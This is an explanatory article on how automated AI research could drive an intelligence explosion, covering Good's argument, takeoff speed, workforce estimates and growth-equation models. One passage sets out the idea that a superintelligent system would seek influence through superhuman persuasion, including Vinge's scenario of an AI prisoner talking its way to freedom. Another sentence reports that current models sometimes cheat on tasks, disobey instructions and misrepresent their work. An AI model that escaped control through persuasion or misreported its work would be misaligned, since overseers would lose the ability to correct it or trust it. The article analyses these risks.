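# How a language model could rapidly become superintelligent, what the early stages would look like, and why persuasion might come first

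## What the scenario claims and where language models stand

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI itself, in which advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months or less. The idea is about sixty years old. Recent forecasts tie it to large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In these forecasts, AI companies hand more and more of their research to language models. The research speeds up and produces better models, which then take over still more of it. The forecast end point is superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In some versions, such a system would first gain influence by persuading people.

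### How a chatbot is made

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train it to predict text. They feed in a passage from a book, a web page or a computer program, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. An automatic procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. Over trillions of fragments, the network learns much more than grammar, because predicting the next line of a chemistry textbook well requires something that works like knowledge of chemistry.

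At this stage the network only continues documents. A question typed into it may produce an answer or five more questions, since web pages contain both. Further training, called post-training, turns the network into an assistant. Developers show it worked examples of good replies and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this well because a computer can check the result. Chan, Winter and colleagues explain in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that models in those fields learn from whether their own attempts succeed, which reduces the need for human examples. Models also learn to write out their working at length before they answer, which uses more compute (hardware and processing time) per question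 and tends to give better answers. According to heise's summary, *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 attributes a growing part of recent progress to post-training.

Developers add tools last. A language model outputs only text, so they connect it to an ordinary program that checks the output for commands in an agreed format, such as a command to run code or open a web page. The program carries out each command and adds the result to the text that the model processes next. Developers call the combination an agent when they let it repeat this cycle over many steps, for instance to find and fix the cause of a software crash.

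In most deployed systems, the model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so it does not grow steadily more capable by chatting or by reflecting on itself. When forecasters write of a language model "becoming" superintelligent, they usually mean a succession of models, each trained with better methods than the last. The scenario is therefore largely a claim about the speed of AI research.

That research was already fast when humans did nearly all of it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the computation used in leading training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, while better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year. Multiplying the two gives a more than tenfold yearly rise in "effective" training compute. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, produced grammatical but essentially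 meaningless text. About four years later, its GPT-4 answered sophisticated questions about science and law. Training GPT-4 took between 100,000 and a million times as much effective compute as training GPT-2.

### Good's argument

The reasoning behind the scenario is much older than the technology. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", as Muehlhauser records in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). The statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism. Good (1962) imagined teaching a machine its own construction and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. Three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he gave the argument its standard form. Step by step, and with one link filled in, it runs:

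1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any human can. If humans designed it, those better machines include some that are better than itself.
4. The same holds for its successor, and for the successor's successor, until human intelligence is far behind.

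Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Popular quotations often drop this condition, but Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) includes it, along with Good's forecast that such a machine would more likely than not arrive before the year 2000. Good was wrong about the date but closer on the design, which he expected to include "vast artificial neural circuitry". His argument does not depend on the date, though the error is some reason to distrust confident dates in this area.

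Most of the difficulty is in step 4, which assumes that a more intelligent machine is always a better designer and that there is always a better design to find. Even if both are true, it follows only that intelligence keeps rising. It could still stay below a fixed limit, just as the sequence 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, ... keeps rising but never reaches 2. Whether the gains grow or shrink from one generation to the next is an empirical question, so we can't answer it by defining ultraintelligence.

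In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers restates the argument as three explicit premises. First, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. Second, soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than any human. Third, soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, which is a higher bar for superintelligence than most forecasters set. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, unwillingness or deliberate prevention. Chalmers also assumes, for the sake of argument, that one can measure intelligence and compare it across systems, though he accepts that some people would deny this. By "soon" he means within decades, so one could accept the whole argument and still expect the takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, to take decades.

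The language-model version makes many more claims. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* starts from AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do the job of an expert AI researcher. It describes a company running enough copies of it to match perhaps 100 million researchers, and argues that they could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. The gain would be at least 100,000-fold, comparable to the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but starting from a system already as good as the experts. This version also requires less at the outset than Good's, because the machine only has to be good at AI research, rather than surpass humans at everything. Most AI research consists of reading, thinking, writing code and running experiments on a computer.

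### Some terms

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. If the loop accelerates progress enough, it leads to an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues focus on a software-driven explosion, in which better algorithms, data and code accelerate progress enough without new chip factories.

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes weak self-improvement, where a system gets better within a fixed method and then levels off, from strong self-improvement, where the system improves its own capacity to improve. It places virtually all current systems in the weak category and finds no deployed system that has convincingly achieved the strong kind. The scenario may not require strong self-improvement in any single model. If a company's models write the code that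 trains their successors, the company has a feedback loop even if no single model can inspect and rewrite itself.

"Singularity" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In futurism it is the period when AI progress outruns human foresight; Vinge, who brought the word into this debate, described a point at which existing models of the world stop being usable. In mathematics it is a point where a quantity goes to infinity in a finite time. Chalmers quotes an illustration of the mathematical sense that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of work, and that machines running on those computers do the work. The first doubling takes two years. The machines now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The total is

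$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years},$$

and by the end of the fourth year speed has passed every finite value. Physics forbids that, as Chalmers says. His point is that the process could still carry speed and intelligence a long way past the human range before any physical limit stopped it.

### Fast and abrupt

How long a takeoff lasts and whether it contains a jump in capability are separate questions, and people often answer one when asked the other.

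Take an imaginary index of AI ability that stands at 1 and doubles every month. After a year it stands at 4,096. By any ordinary standard that is extremely fast, yet on no single day does the index rise by more than about 2.3%, and anyone who measured it every morning could have predicted the next morning's figure. Now take a second index that stays at 1 for ten years, doubles overnight, and stays at 2 for another ten. That one has a jump in it, and its average growth over the twenty years is about 3.5% a year. (Appearances also depend on how often people get to look. If the company behind the first index released a model only every three months, the public would see steps of eightfold.)

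The usual vocabulary adds to the confusion. "Slow takeoff" is associated with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains his view in terms of world economic output, which now doubles about every 25 years. Christiano expects a four-year period in which output doubles before any one-year period in which it does. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, so even this "slow" takeoff would be faster than any past growth of the world economy. The LessWrong author Raemon, in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead, and weakly expects a smooth takeoff to finish at an earlier date because AI would start contributing to AI development sooner.

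### Three claims in one

With speed and abruptness apart, the scenario divides into three claims, and evidence for one may do very little for the others.

One claim is that AI can go from roughly human ability to superintelligence in months, or perhaps a year or two. This claim is about research productivity, which people can in principle measure as it changes.

Another claim is that the gain can be sudden, meaning that one system is far more capable than any before it, with few intermediate systems that people could have learned from. Growth in the index that doubles monthly would be rapid but not sudden.

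The remaining claim is that a superintelligent system would seek influence by persuading people before it used other means, such as breaking into computers or acquiring money. Its supporters usually mean superhuman persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs or actions more reliably than the best human persuaders can. Vinge's essay presents an early form of the idea, in which the reader imagines being confined to a house with only a limited data connection to captors who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner lasts about half a minute for the captors. Vinge argues that, over some years of their own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom.

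The story favors persuasion from the start because the prisoner has little except words to work with, whereas present-day agents can also run code and use the web. The persuasion claim also assumes that the system seeks influence and that persuasion would serve it better than the alternatives. A rapid or sudden gain in ability would not establish either assumption. The claim could also prove partly true without an intelligence explosion, if an otherwise ordinary model turned out to be exceptionally persuasive. People could also direct the persuasion themselves. Chan and colleagues worry that people with privileged access to a leading model might use it to target key decision-makers.

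### The strongest models in December 2026

The best language models now do original work in some fields but still fail at tasks that experienced professionals can do. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams, in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026), reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day. By Alpöge's account, relayed in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Three months earlier, according to Scientific American's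 *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis and produced only a related result. In physics, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits the models it announced on 9 November with solving two open problems about black holes during testing. In software, Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that AI systems' share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, though this doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. They find that the best systems can complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, whereas in 2023 the limit was tasks that take seconds. They also find that the systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging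 problems, which experienced human researchers can solve in hours or days.

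## How language models speed up the building of their successors

A better model comes from many small improvements, each of which takes labour to find. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how researchers design a change, write tests to judge it, build the software to try it at scale and catch the bugs. If the change improves results, it goes into a core training run, the expensive run that produces the next main model. Language models now help with nearly all of this work. One cycle of the loop is complete when that help leads to a better model and the company uses the new model to work on the next round of improvements.

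### Once around the loop

Suppose a researcher suspects that a different mix of training data would make a model better at programming. OpenAI uses a classification from the research organisation Epoch AI to divide the work that follows into six phases: deciding what to pursue, designing the idea, writing code and building datasets, running the training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them.

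Agents write much of the code and also repair the systems that run it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude went through the running jobs, changed one setting at a time and found the obscure debugging flag responsible. This took about two hours. Anthropic would normally expect it to take two or three days.

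Models do best when someone else has set the goal and a computer can measure progress towards it. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Faster training code lets our researcher try more data mixes on the same chips, though code that engineers have already tuned for months presumably leaves less room for improvement.

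Agents can propose experiments too. Anthropic gave a team of them an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute. But the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which is a good part of the difficulty in research.

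Judgement about what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher was about to take a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another model, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the model's suggestion in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and in 64% for the best model of April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, these figures show improvement between models, but not that any model has better judgement than human researchers in general.

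People still decide what to work on. At OpenAI, they set priorities and choose which results to pursue, and very little of what the agents write is high-level planning.

If the new data mix passes its tests, it goes into the next core training run, and the resulting model returns to the same six phases. Chan and colleagues treat each better model as an addition to the research workforce. Humans can stay in this loop. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) studies improvement in the whole research system, including its staff. He tracks how long a gain takes to increase the system's research ability, and what fraction of the gain remains by then. If a new model could raise research productivity by 20%, but failed tests and queues for human review waste half of that potential, productivity rises by 10%.

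*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) splits the loop into links that one could try to measure. More efficient algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models find further efficiencies. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%, and multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the whole loop. To take invented numbers, if 1% better algorithms raised capability by 0.5%, and 1% more capability raised the rate of discovery by 0.6%, then 1% better algorithms would make discovery 0.3% faster. A model might become much better at finding optimisations without improving at law or medicine. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI research could then accelerate with little effect on the wider world.

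Outsiders can check little of this. METR, an evaluation group, says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### Where the gains come from

A research finding may lead to a better model, a cheaper one, or a better way to use the company's existing model. The delay before a finding is useful varies widely.

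| Source of gain | What the company gets | New training run? | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper training | The same ability for less compute, or more ability for the same compute | Yes, a full one | Months |
| Cheaper running | More copies, or faster ones, on the same chips | None for better serving software; a smaller run for a smaller model | Days to months |
| Post-training on automatically checked tasks | Higher success rates on those tasks and similar ones | No full run, only extra training of an existing model | Days to months |
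| AI-built training environments | More kinds of task for post-training | No full run, only extra training of an existing model | Days to months |
| Better tools around the model | Success at tasks that the bare model fails | No | As soon as the tools work |
| More thinking time per question | Better answers at a higher price | No, if the model can already use the time | Immediate |
| New architecture | Sometimes a large gain across the board | Yes, a full one | Months, after a discovery that may take years |

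Training efficiency is the gain that researchers have measured for longest. The training needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Chan and colleagues use a faster estimate, in which efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, or grows more than sixfold a year. The two figures measure different things, and a model that only matches GPT-2 lacks most of what users now want. At either rate, the company has to wait for the benefit, because training a leading model can take three months or more.

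Reducing running costs acts more directly on the loop, since halving the cost of running a copy doubles the number of copies that the same budget can run. Chan and colleagues cite price falls of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year for a given level of performance, depending on the level, partly because of better hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a much lower figure, about threefold a year, from a study that looked only at open models and excluded the effect of falling chip prices. The paper attributes most of that gain to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. If so, much of the saving depends on someone first building the large model.

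Post-training on checked tasks improves an existing model, but it needs a supply of tasks. The blog post *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes how specialist companies make them. A company picks a narrow line of work, such as cross-border leveraged buyouts, and hires an expert in it to design a training environment, which is a simulated workplace with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. AI developers buy these environments by the thousand. Agents could help build them faster, starting with the interview of the expert.

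Improvements to scaffolding, the software that turns a model into an agent, can raise the agent's performance the same day. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites an analysis which found that a single innovation in scaffolding, prompting or fine-tuning often improved performance in a particular domain more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and occasionally about as much as a hundredfold increase would. Letting the model think longer is just as quick to introduce, but it uses more chip time on every answer, and chips that spend ten times as long on one problem are not available for nine others.

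New architectures, or designs for the network itself, are the least predictable source. Anthropic gives the Transformer, the design behind current language models, as an example, and says that ideas of this size arrive years apart. In between, developers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, which suits agents well. Some architectural gains appear only in large models. Chan and colleagues note that the Transformer helps much less at low training compute than at high. Many agents running small experiments might therefore overlook the next such advance.

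Nearly all of these numbers measure efficiency, because it is easier to quantify than capability. Forethought thinks that gains in capability, meaning that a model can do something earlier ones couldn't, may have mattered more. There is no good unit for measuring the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT, a version of the same model that OpenAI modified for conversation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* still lists the rate of progress in post-training as an open problem.

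### Software, chip technology and chip production

All the gains so far are software, in the broad sense of everything except the chips. AI could also improve the chips or help to make more of them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates three feedback loops on this basis:

- In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data, post-training and the tools around models. The hardware can stay as it is.
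- In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work of semiconductor companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. The same number of factories then produces better chips.
- In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run more chip factories, and eventually mine and transport the raw materials as well.

The software loop is the fastest because it requires no manufacturing. Its main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months. Post-training takes much less. The chip technology loop takes many months because factories have to adopt a better design and then print a stock of new chips. The chip production loop takes years because it requires new factories. In the two years a chipmaker spent building one factory, an AI company with a three-month cycle could complete the software loop eight times.

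The slower loops still matter because they could speed up software progress that has slowed for lack of compute. Forethought expects the software loop to still be running when AI-designed chips, and then AI-built factories, arrive.

### Why AI companies might automate their own research first

AI research is mostly digital work, and much of it has clear measures of success, such as a model's error rate or the time a training run takes. Chan and colleagues think that AI companies may well automate it before most other work, partly for this reason and partly because they know their own workflows best, hold detailed data on them, and would gain a large advantage over competitors by succeeding first. Chip design looks harder to automate. It is also largely desk work, but Forethought notes that much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice at firms outside the AI industry, and that testing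 an idea requires physical experiments.

The argument is weaker for the parts of research that can't be scored. It may take years to learn whether a company chose the right problem, so a model has little feedback to train on. Agents also need help on longer jobs. At OpenAI, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottleneck. Anthropic sees a similar situation but is more optimistic. It argues that even if Claude never learns to choose problems well, people could concentrate on choosing them, and each researcher would then direct far more work than before.

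### The size of the automated workforce

If companies did automate the whole job, how many researchers would their chips amount to? Chan and colleagues work this out in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model produces. They estimate that OpenAI alone has enough hardware for running models to generate about $10^{13}$ tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models put out an average of $5 \times 10^5$ tokens in runs of up to eight hours, one human working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives

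$$\frac{10^{13}\ \text{tokens per day}}{5 \times 10^{5}\ \text{tokens per researcher-day}} = 2 \times 10^{7},$$

or 20 million researcher-equivalents. The number of tokens in a day's research could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, so the range runs from $2 \times 10^6$ to $2 \times 10^8$. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers.

The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, which estimates 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate depends heavily on how many tokens count as a human working day. If people think at 380 words a minute, a working day is about 240,000 tokens, and OpenAI's output equals that of 80 million workers. Counting the tokens that GPT-5 used on software tasks of known length instead gives between 2.4 million and 24 million. An older approach divides OpenAI's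 computing power by an estimate of the human brain's and gives only about 100,000.

Chan and colleagues assume that expert-level systems will need about as much computing power to run as today's. Today's systems can't do the whole job, so nobody could deploy 20 million AI researchers now, and a system that could do it might be much larger or need to think for much longer. But even if it needed 100 times as much computing power, the estimate would still be 200,000. The requirement would have to rise 2,000-fold before the estimate fell to 10,000, roughly Epoch AI's figure for the combined staff of the leading companies, including non-researchers. The calculation also leaves OpenAI no chips for its customers, but if it kept nine-tenths of its capacity for them, it would still have the equivalent of 2 million researchers.

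A more serious problem is that the figure measures only the volume of work. Chan and colleagues concede that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. Copies of the same model may also work on the same idea or wait for the same chips to test it.

The workforce would also grow as models became cheaper to run. Chan and colleagues calculate that, at full automation, the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the workforce by 100 within months or years. The US researcher population took seven decades to grow that much. The price falls they cite imply a range of about eight months to a little over two years. With a threefold gain each year, it would take more than four years. A hundred times as many researchers would also produce less than a hundred times the progress if each discovery is harder to make than the last.

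## Whether the feedback loop accelerates or fades

Once AI does all the research at a company, better software gives the company more research labour, but it also leaves fewer easy discoveries. If the labour grows fast enough to make up for the harder discoveries, progress accelerates. Otherwise, each advance takes longer than the last. Most recent models of an intelligence explosion borrow an equation that economists developed for human researchers, who face the same problem.

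### The growth equation

Let $A$ stand for the quality of a company's AI software and $E$ for its effective research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it. Chan and colleagues write the speed of progress as

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}.$$

The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra researchers help. At λ = 1, twice the labour gives twice the speed. At λ = 0.5 it gives only 1.4 times the speed, because researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly discoveries get harder. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by $A$, which turns the speed into a percentage growth rate:

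$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{-\beta}E^{\lambda}.$$

If β is 1 and the staff stays the same, each doubling of software quality halves the growth rate, so the next doubling takes twice as long.

Full automation changes this, because $E$ now depends on $A$. If the improvements make models cheaper to run, $E$ is proportional to $A$, because the same chips run proportionally more copies. If the improvements make models more capable, the link is less clear. Chan and colleagues assume proportionality there too, and admit that the assumption is questionable. Replacing $E$ with $kA$, where $k$ is a constant, gives

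$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{\lambda-\beta}, \qquad c = k^{\lambda}.$$

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and progress accelerates. If they are equal, the growth rate stays constant. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls, so each doubling takes longer than the one before, although the software still improves without limit in this model. Researchers usually state the condition in terms of the returns to research effort, $r = \lambda/\beta$. Progress accelerates when $r$ is above 1 and fades when it is below 1.

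Researchers can estimate this ratio from history. If software quality has been growing at a steady percentage rate, then $A^{-\beta}E^{\lambda}$ has stayed constant, and that is possible only if

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{\text{growth rate of software quality}}{\text{growth rate of research labour}}.$$

If software quality doubled twice while the number of researchers doubled once, $r$ is 2. Forethought made this comparison for several areas of machine learning and computer science, and found that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put $r$ above 1.

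When $A$ measures running costs, the equation describes a growing number of researchers whose intelligence stays the same. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this a "labour explosion". He treats it as a rough lower bound, because the automated researchers could also work on making AI more capable.

### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues illustrate the accelerating case with Ho and Whitfill's 2025 estimates for three subfields of AI research. Across the three, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the growth rate by $2^{0.39} \approx 1.31$, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

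For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, the recent pace for training efficiency. The second then takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6 and the fourth 2.0. A tenfold rise in the growth rate requires $\log_2(10)/0.39 \approx 8.5$ doublings. Chan and colleagues round up to nine, which take

$$4.5 \times \frac{1-0.76^{9}}{1-0.76} \approx 17 \text{ months}.$$

By then, software quality has risen 512-fold, and progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks. Much of the gain comes late, since quality after twelve months is only about 13 times its starting level, compared with about 6 times if the pace had never changed.

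The example assumes complete automation from the first day, a constant $r$, and no shortage of compute or data. But it also assumes that the automated workforce starts at today's pace, which is cautious. If a company could run millions of capable automated researchers at once, the first doubling would presumably take less than 4.5 months.

The 17-month estimate also depends on the difference between λ and β, which determines how quickly progress accelerates. If both numbers are halved, to 0.70 and 0.505, their ratio $r$ is still 1.39, so progress still accelerates, but the tenfold speed-up takes about 32 months. The smaller λ may well be more realistic. With a λ of 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas in the economic theory behind the equation, as Ord sets it out, λ is at most 1.

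### How well anyone knows r

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of $r$ for the three subfields run from 1.2 to 1.9, all of which imply acceleration. The 90% credible intervals, meaning ranges that have a 90% chance of containing the true value if the model is right, are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values below 1, at which each doubling would take longer than the last. With β at 1.01 and $r$ at 0.38, each would take about 54% longer, instead of 24% less.

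Part of the uncertainty comes from how Ho and Whitfill measured labour, which was by counting the different authors who had published in each field. A narrow definition of the field leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped, and a broad one includes people who contributed little. These errors bias the estimate of $r$ only if the miscounted group grew at a different rate from everyone else. For example, if software quality and the true workforce both doubled twice while the number of counted authors doubled once, the estimate would be 2 instead of the correct value of 1.

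Compute is the main reason to suspect the estimates are too high. AI companies added computing hardware rapidly in the same years as they added researchers, so some of the progress attributed to research may have depended on the extra hardware. Chan and colleagues expect $r$ would be lower if compute stayed fixed or grew slowly, as it would in a software-driven explosion.

Other omissions make the estimates too low. Most leave out post-training and better tools around the model. They also measure research labour by headcount. If adding more researchers can't make up for a lack of exceptional ones, more capable models add more to $E$ than the proportional rule implies.

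The estimates may measure the wrong $A$. They use training efficiency, but the size of an automated workforce depends most directly on running costs, and nobody knows whether research effort has similar returns for both. Epoch AI also lists the strength of compute bottlenecks among the big open questions about software progress.

Applying the equation to an intelligence explosion also requires a large extrapolation. Economists have tested it against growth of a few percent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would bring double-digit growth or more, from a workforce far larger than any in history. λ probably would not stay constant, because even a very large workforce has to solve some problems in sequence. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that adding agents and compute will bring increasing repetition and waste, making progress closer to linear than exponential. In the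 equation, λ would then shrink as $E$ grows.

Even a high $r$ can't last forever, because AI progress will eventually hit physical and computational limits. In a simple version of Burtsev's model, improvements get steadily harder as AI nears the limit of the current research approach. If the loop starts out twice as strong as it needs to be and AI's contribution to research stays constant, the loop stops amplifying halfway to that limit, measured on a logarithmic scale of efficiency. A new approach could then move the limit and restart the process.

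On this evidence, $r$ is somewhat more likely above 1 than below, but correcting for compute could reverse that.

### Faster than exponential, without an asymptote

In the 17-month example, the doublings keep getting shorter after the tenfold speed-up. Infinitely many of them fit in before about month 19, when software quality goes to infinity (a vertical asymptote, or mathematical singularity). Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally; modellers use the equation because it may describe much of the growth better than an exponential does.

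Ord also uses the letter $r$, but for the exponent $1+\lambda-\beta$, which is the power of $A$ in the formula for $dA/dt$ under full automation. This exponent and the ratio λ/β both exceed 1 when λ exceeds β, but their values usually differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the ratio is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.3. In the 17-month example both are about 1.39 because β is close to 1, so a mix-up is easy to miss. Below, $r$ continues to mean λ/β.

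In the standard equation, all growth that is faster than exponential ends in an asymptote. Ord shows that this result depends on the equation's particular form. A quantity that squares itself every year, going from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, eventually overtakes every exponential but is still finite on any given date. The general test is whether the times taken by infinitely many small steps upward add up to a finite total. If they do, the curve has an asymptote.

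| $dA/dt$ is proportional to | How $A$ grows | Asymptote? |
|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{A}$ | With the square of time | No |
| $A$ | Exponentially | No |
| $A \log A$ | Doubly exponentially, like the squaring example | No |
| $A (\log A)^2$ | To infinity by a fixed date | Yes |
| $A^{1.39}$, as in the 17-month example | To infinity at about month 19 | Yes |

The $A \log A$ case could arise if $A$ is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little from one another. But the range between exponential growth and an asymptote is narrow here, and Ord says that if this were the whole story, it would be an interesting footnote.

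Generation time widens it. This is how long one trip around the feedback loop takes, from one AI system to the successor it helps build. The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately sped up the search for the next. But a real company has to finish an improvement before using it.

If each trip around the loop takes three months, the company makes forty trips in a decade. Forty finite gains have a finite sum, however large each gain is, so the curve has no vertical asymptote in that decade or any other. The same is true if the trips get shorter, as long as they never take less than some minimum time, even one day.

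An asymptote is possible only if generation time shrinks towards zero, and shrinks fast enough. Halving each trip is fast enough, as in Yudkowsky's series of doublings, which adds up to four years. If the trips instead take 3 months, then 3/2, 3/3, 3/4 and so on, they also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, and there is again no asymptote. Ord's theorem states the full condition. With $T_n$ for the length of trip number $n$ and $\Delta A_n$ for the gain it brings, $A$ reaches an asymptote exactly when

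$$\sum T_n \text{ is finite} \quad\text{and}\quad \sum \Delta A_n \text{ is infinite}.$$

An asymptote requires both conditions. If the trips shorten too slowly, even enormous gains won't produce one. Small and diminishing gains will, as long as they add up without limit and the trips shorten fast enough.

Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. If a three-month trip around the loop improves software 64-fold, which is six doublings, the doubling time is half a month. The doublings in the 17-month example could therefore keep speeding up for a while even if a company still needed three months for each new model, as long as each trip brought a bigger gain than the last. Growth would be faster than exponential but would never reach a vertical asymptote.

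Ord thinks it particularly likely that generation time has a floor. Redesigning the tools around a model can take seconds, but the useful changes probably run out soon if the model itself stays the same. The slower kinds of improvement take months to decades. If the floor holds and each trip still multiplies $A$ by the same factor, progress starts out exponential, at the rate human researchers produce. As AI shortens the trips, growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the trips are as short as they can get, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, then levels off as the software approaches a ceiling.

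Progress could still be fast. Ord points out that if AI sped up the existing trend tenfold without changing its shape, each year would bring a decade of progress.

An explosion is hard to recognise from data. Suppose that a measure of AI ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after that. If the pattern continued, the measure would rise about 310-fold in a year, but its curve would never have an asymptote. An observer using the standard equation would still expect one. Whether a curve has an asymptote depends on its whole course, so a favourable $r$ over a few years is limited evidence about what comes later.

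Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the measure. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating system, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Some measures could even reach infinity without the model having unlimited abilities. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model can complete at a given success rate. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's test, but a model could achieve that and still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

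### Is today's loop strong enough?

The estimates of $r$ apply to a company that has automated all its research. At present AI does only part of the work, so doubling software quality increases research labour by much less than a factor of two. If it increases labour by 10%, for example, labour grows as $A^{0.14}$ instead of $A$, and the condition for acceleration becomes $0.14 \times r > 1$. With $r$ at 1.39, the product is only 0.19, about a fifth of the threshold. Under the growth equation, this product equals Burtsev's "recursive reproduction number", which compares the research productivity that a gain adds with the extra difficulty that it causes.

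The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that, on the best current data, the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone accelerate. If the threshold for sustaining itself is 1, today's loop is between 0.1 and 0.2. Naam still expects very rapid progress compared with almost any other technology, and adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

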